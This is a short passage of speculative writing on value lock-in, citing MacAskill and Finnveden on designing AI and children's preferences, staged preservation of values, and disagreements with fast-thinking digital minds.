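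Moral progress may also depend on new people who don't inherit all their parents' opinions. MacAskill worries about what happens once people can design the preferences of the AIs, and perhaps the children, that come after them. Even without a dictator, each generation could build its own morality into the next. A dictatorship that did this might need no surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it.

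Finnveden and colleagues think people could decide in stages what to preserve. A society could first make itself safe from war and coups, then spend centuries working out what else to preserve. It could also allow its institutions to change only through processes it approved of, such as voting or moral reflection. This seems much better than fixing a full set of values, but MacAskill warns that even a few minimal norms could lead step by step to a more complete lock-in.

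Fast minds and humans might also disagree about whether a settlement was hasty. At s = 1,000, minds that spent three calendar years on a settlement would have 3,000 subjective years to deliberate and might not consider it hasty, even though American voters would choose a president at most once in that time.
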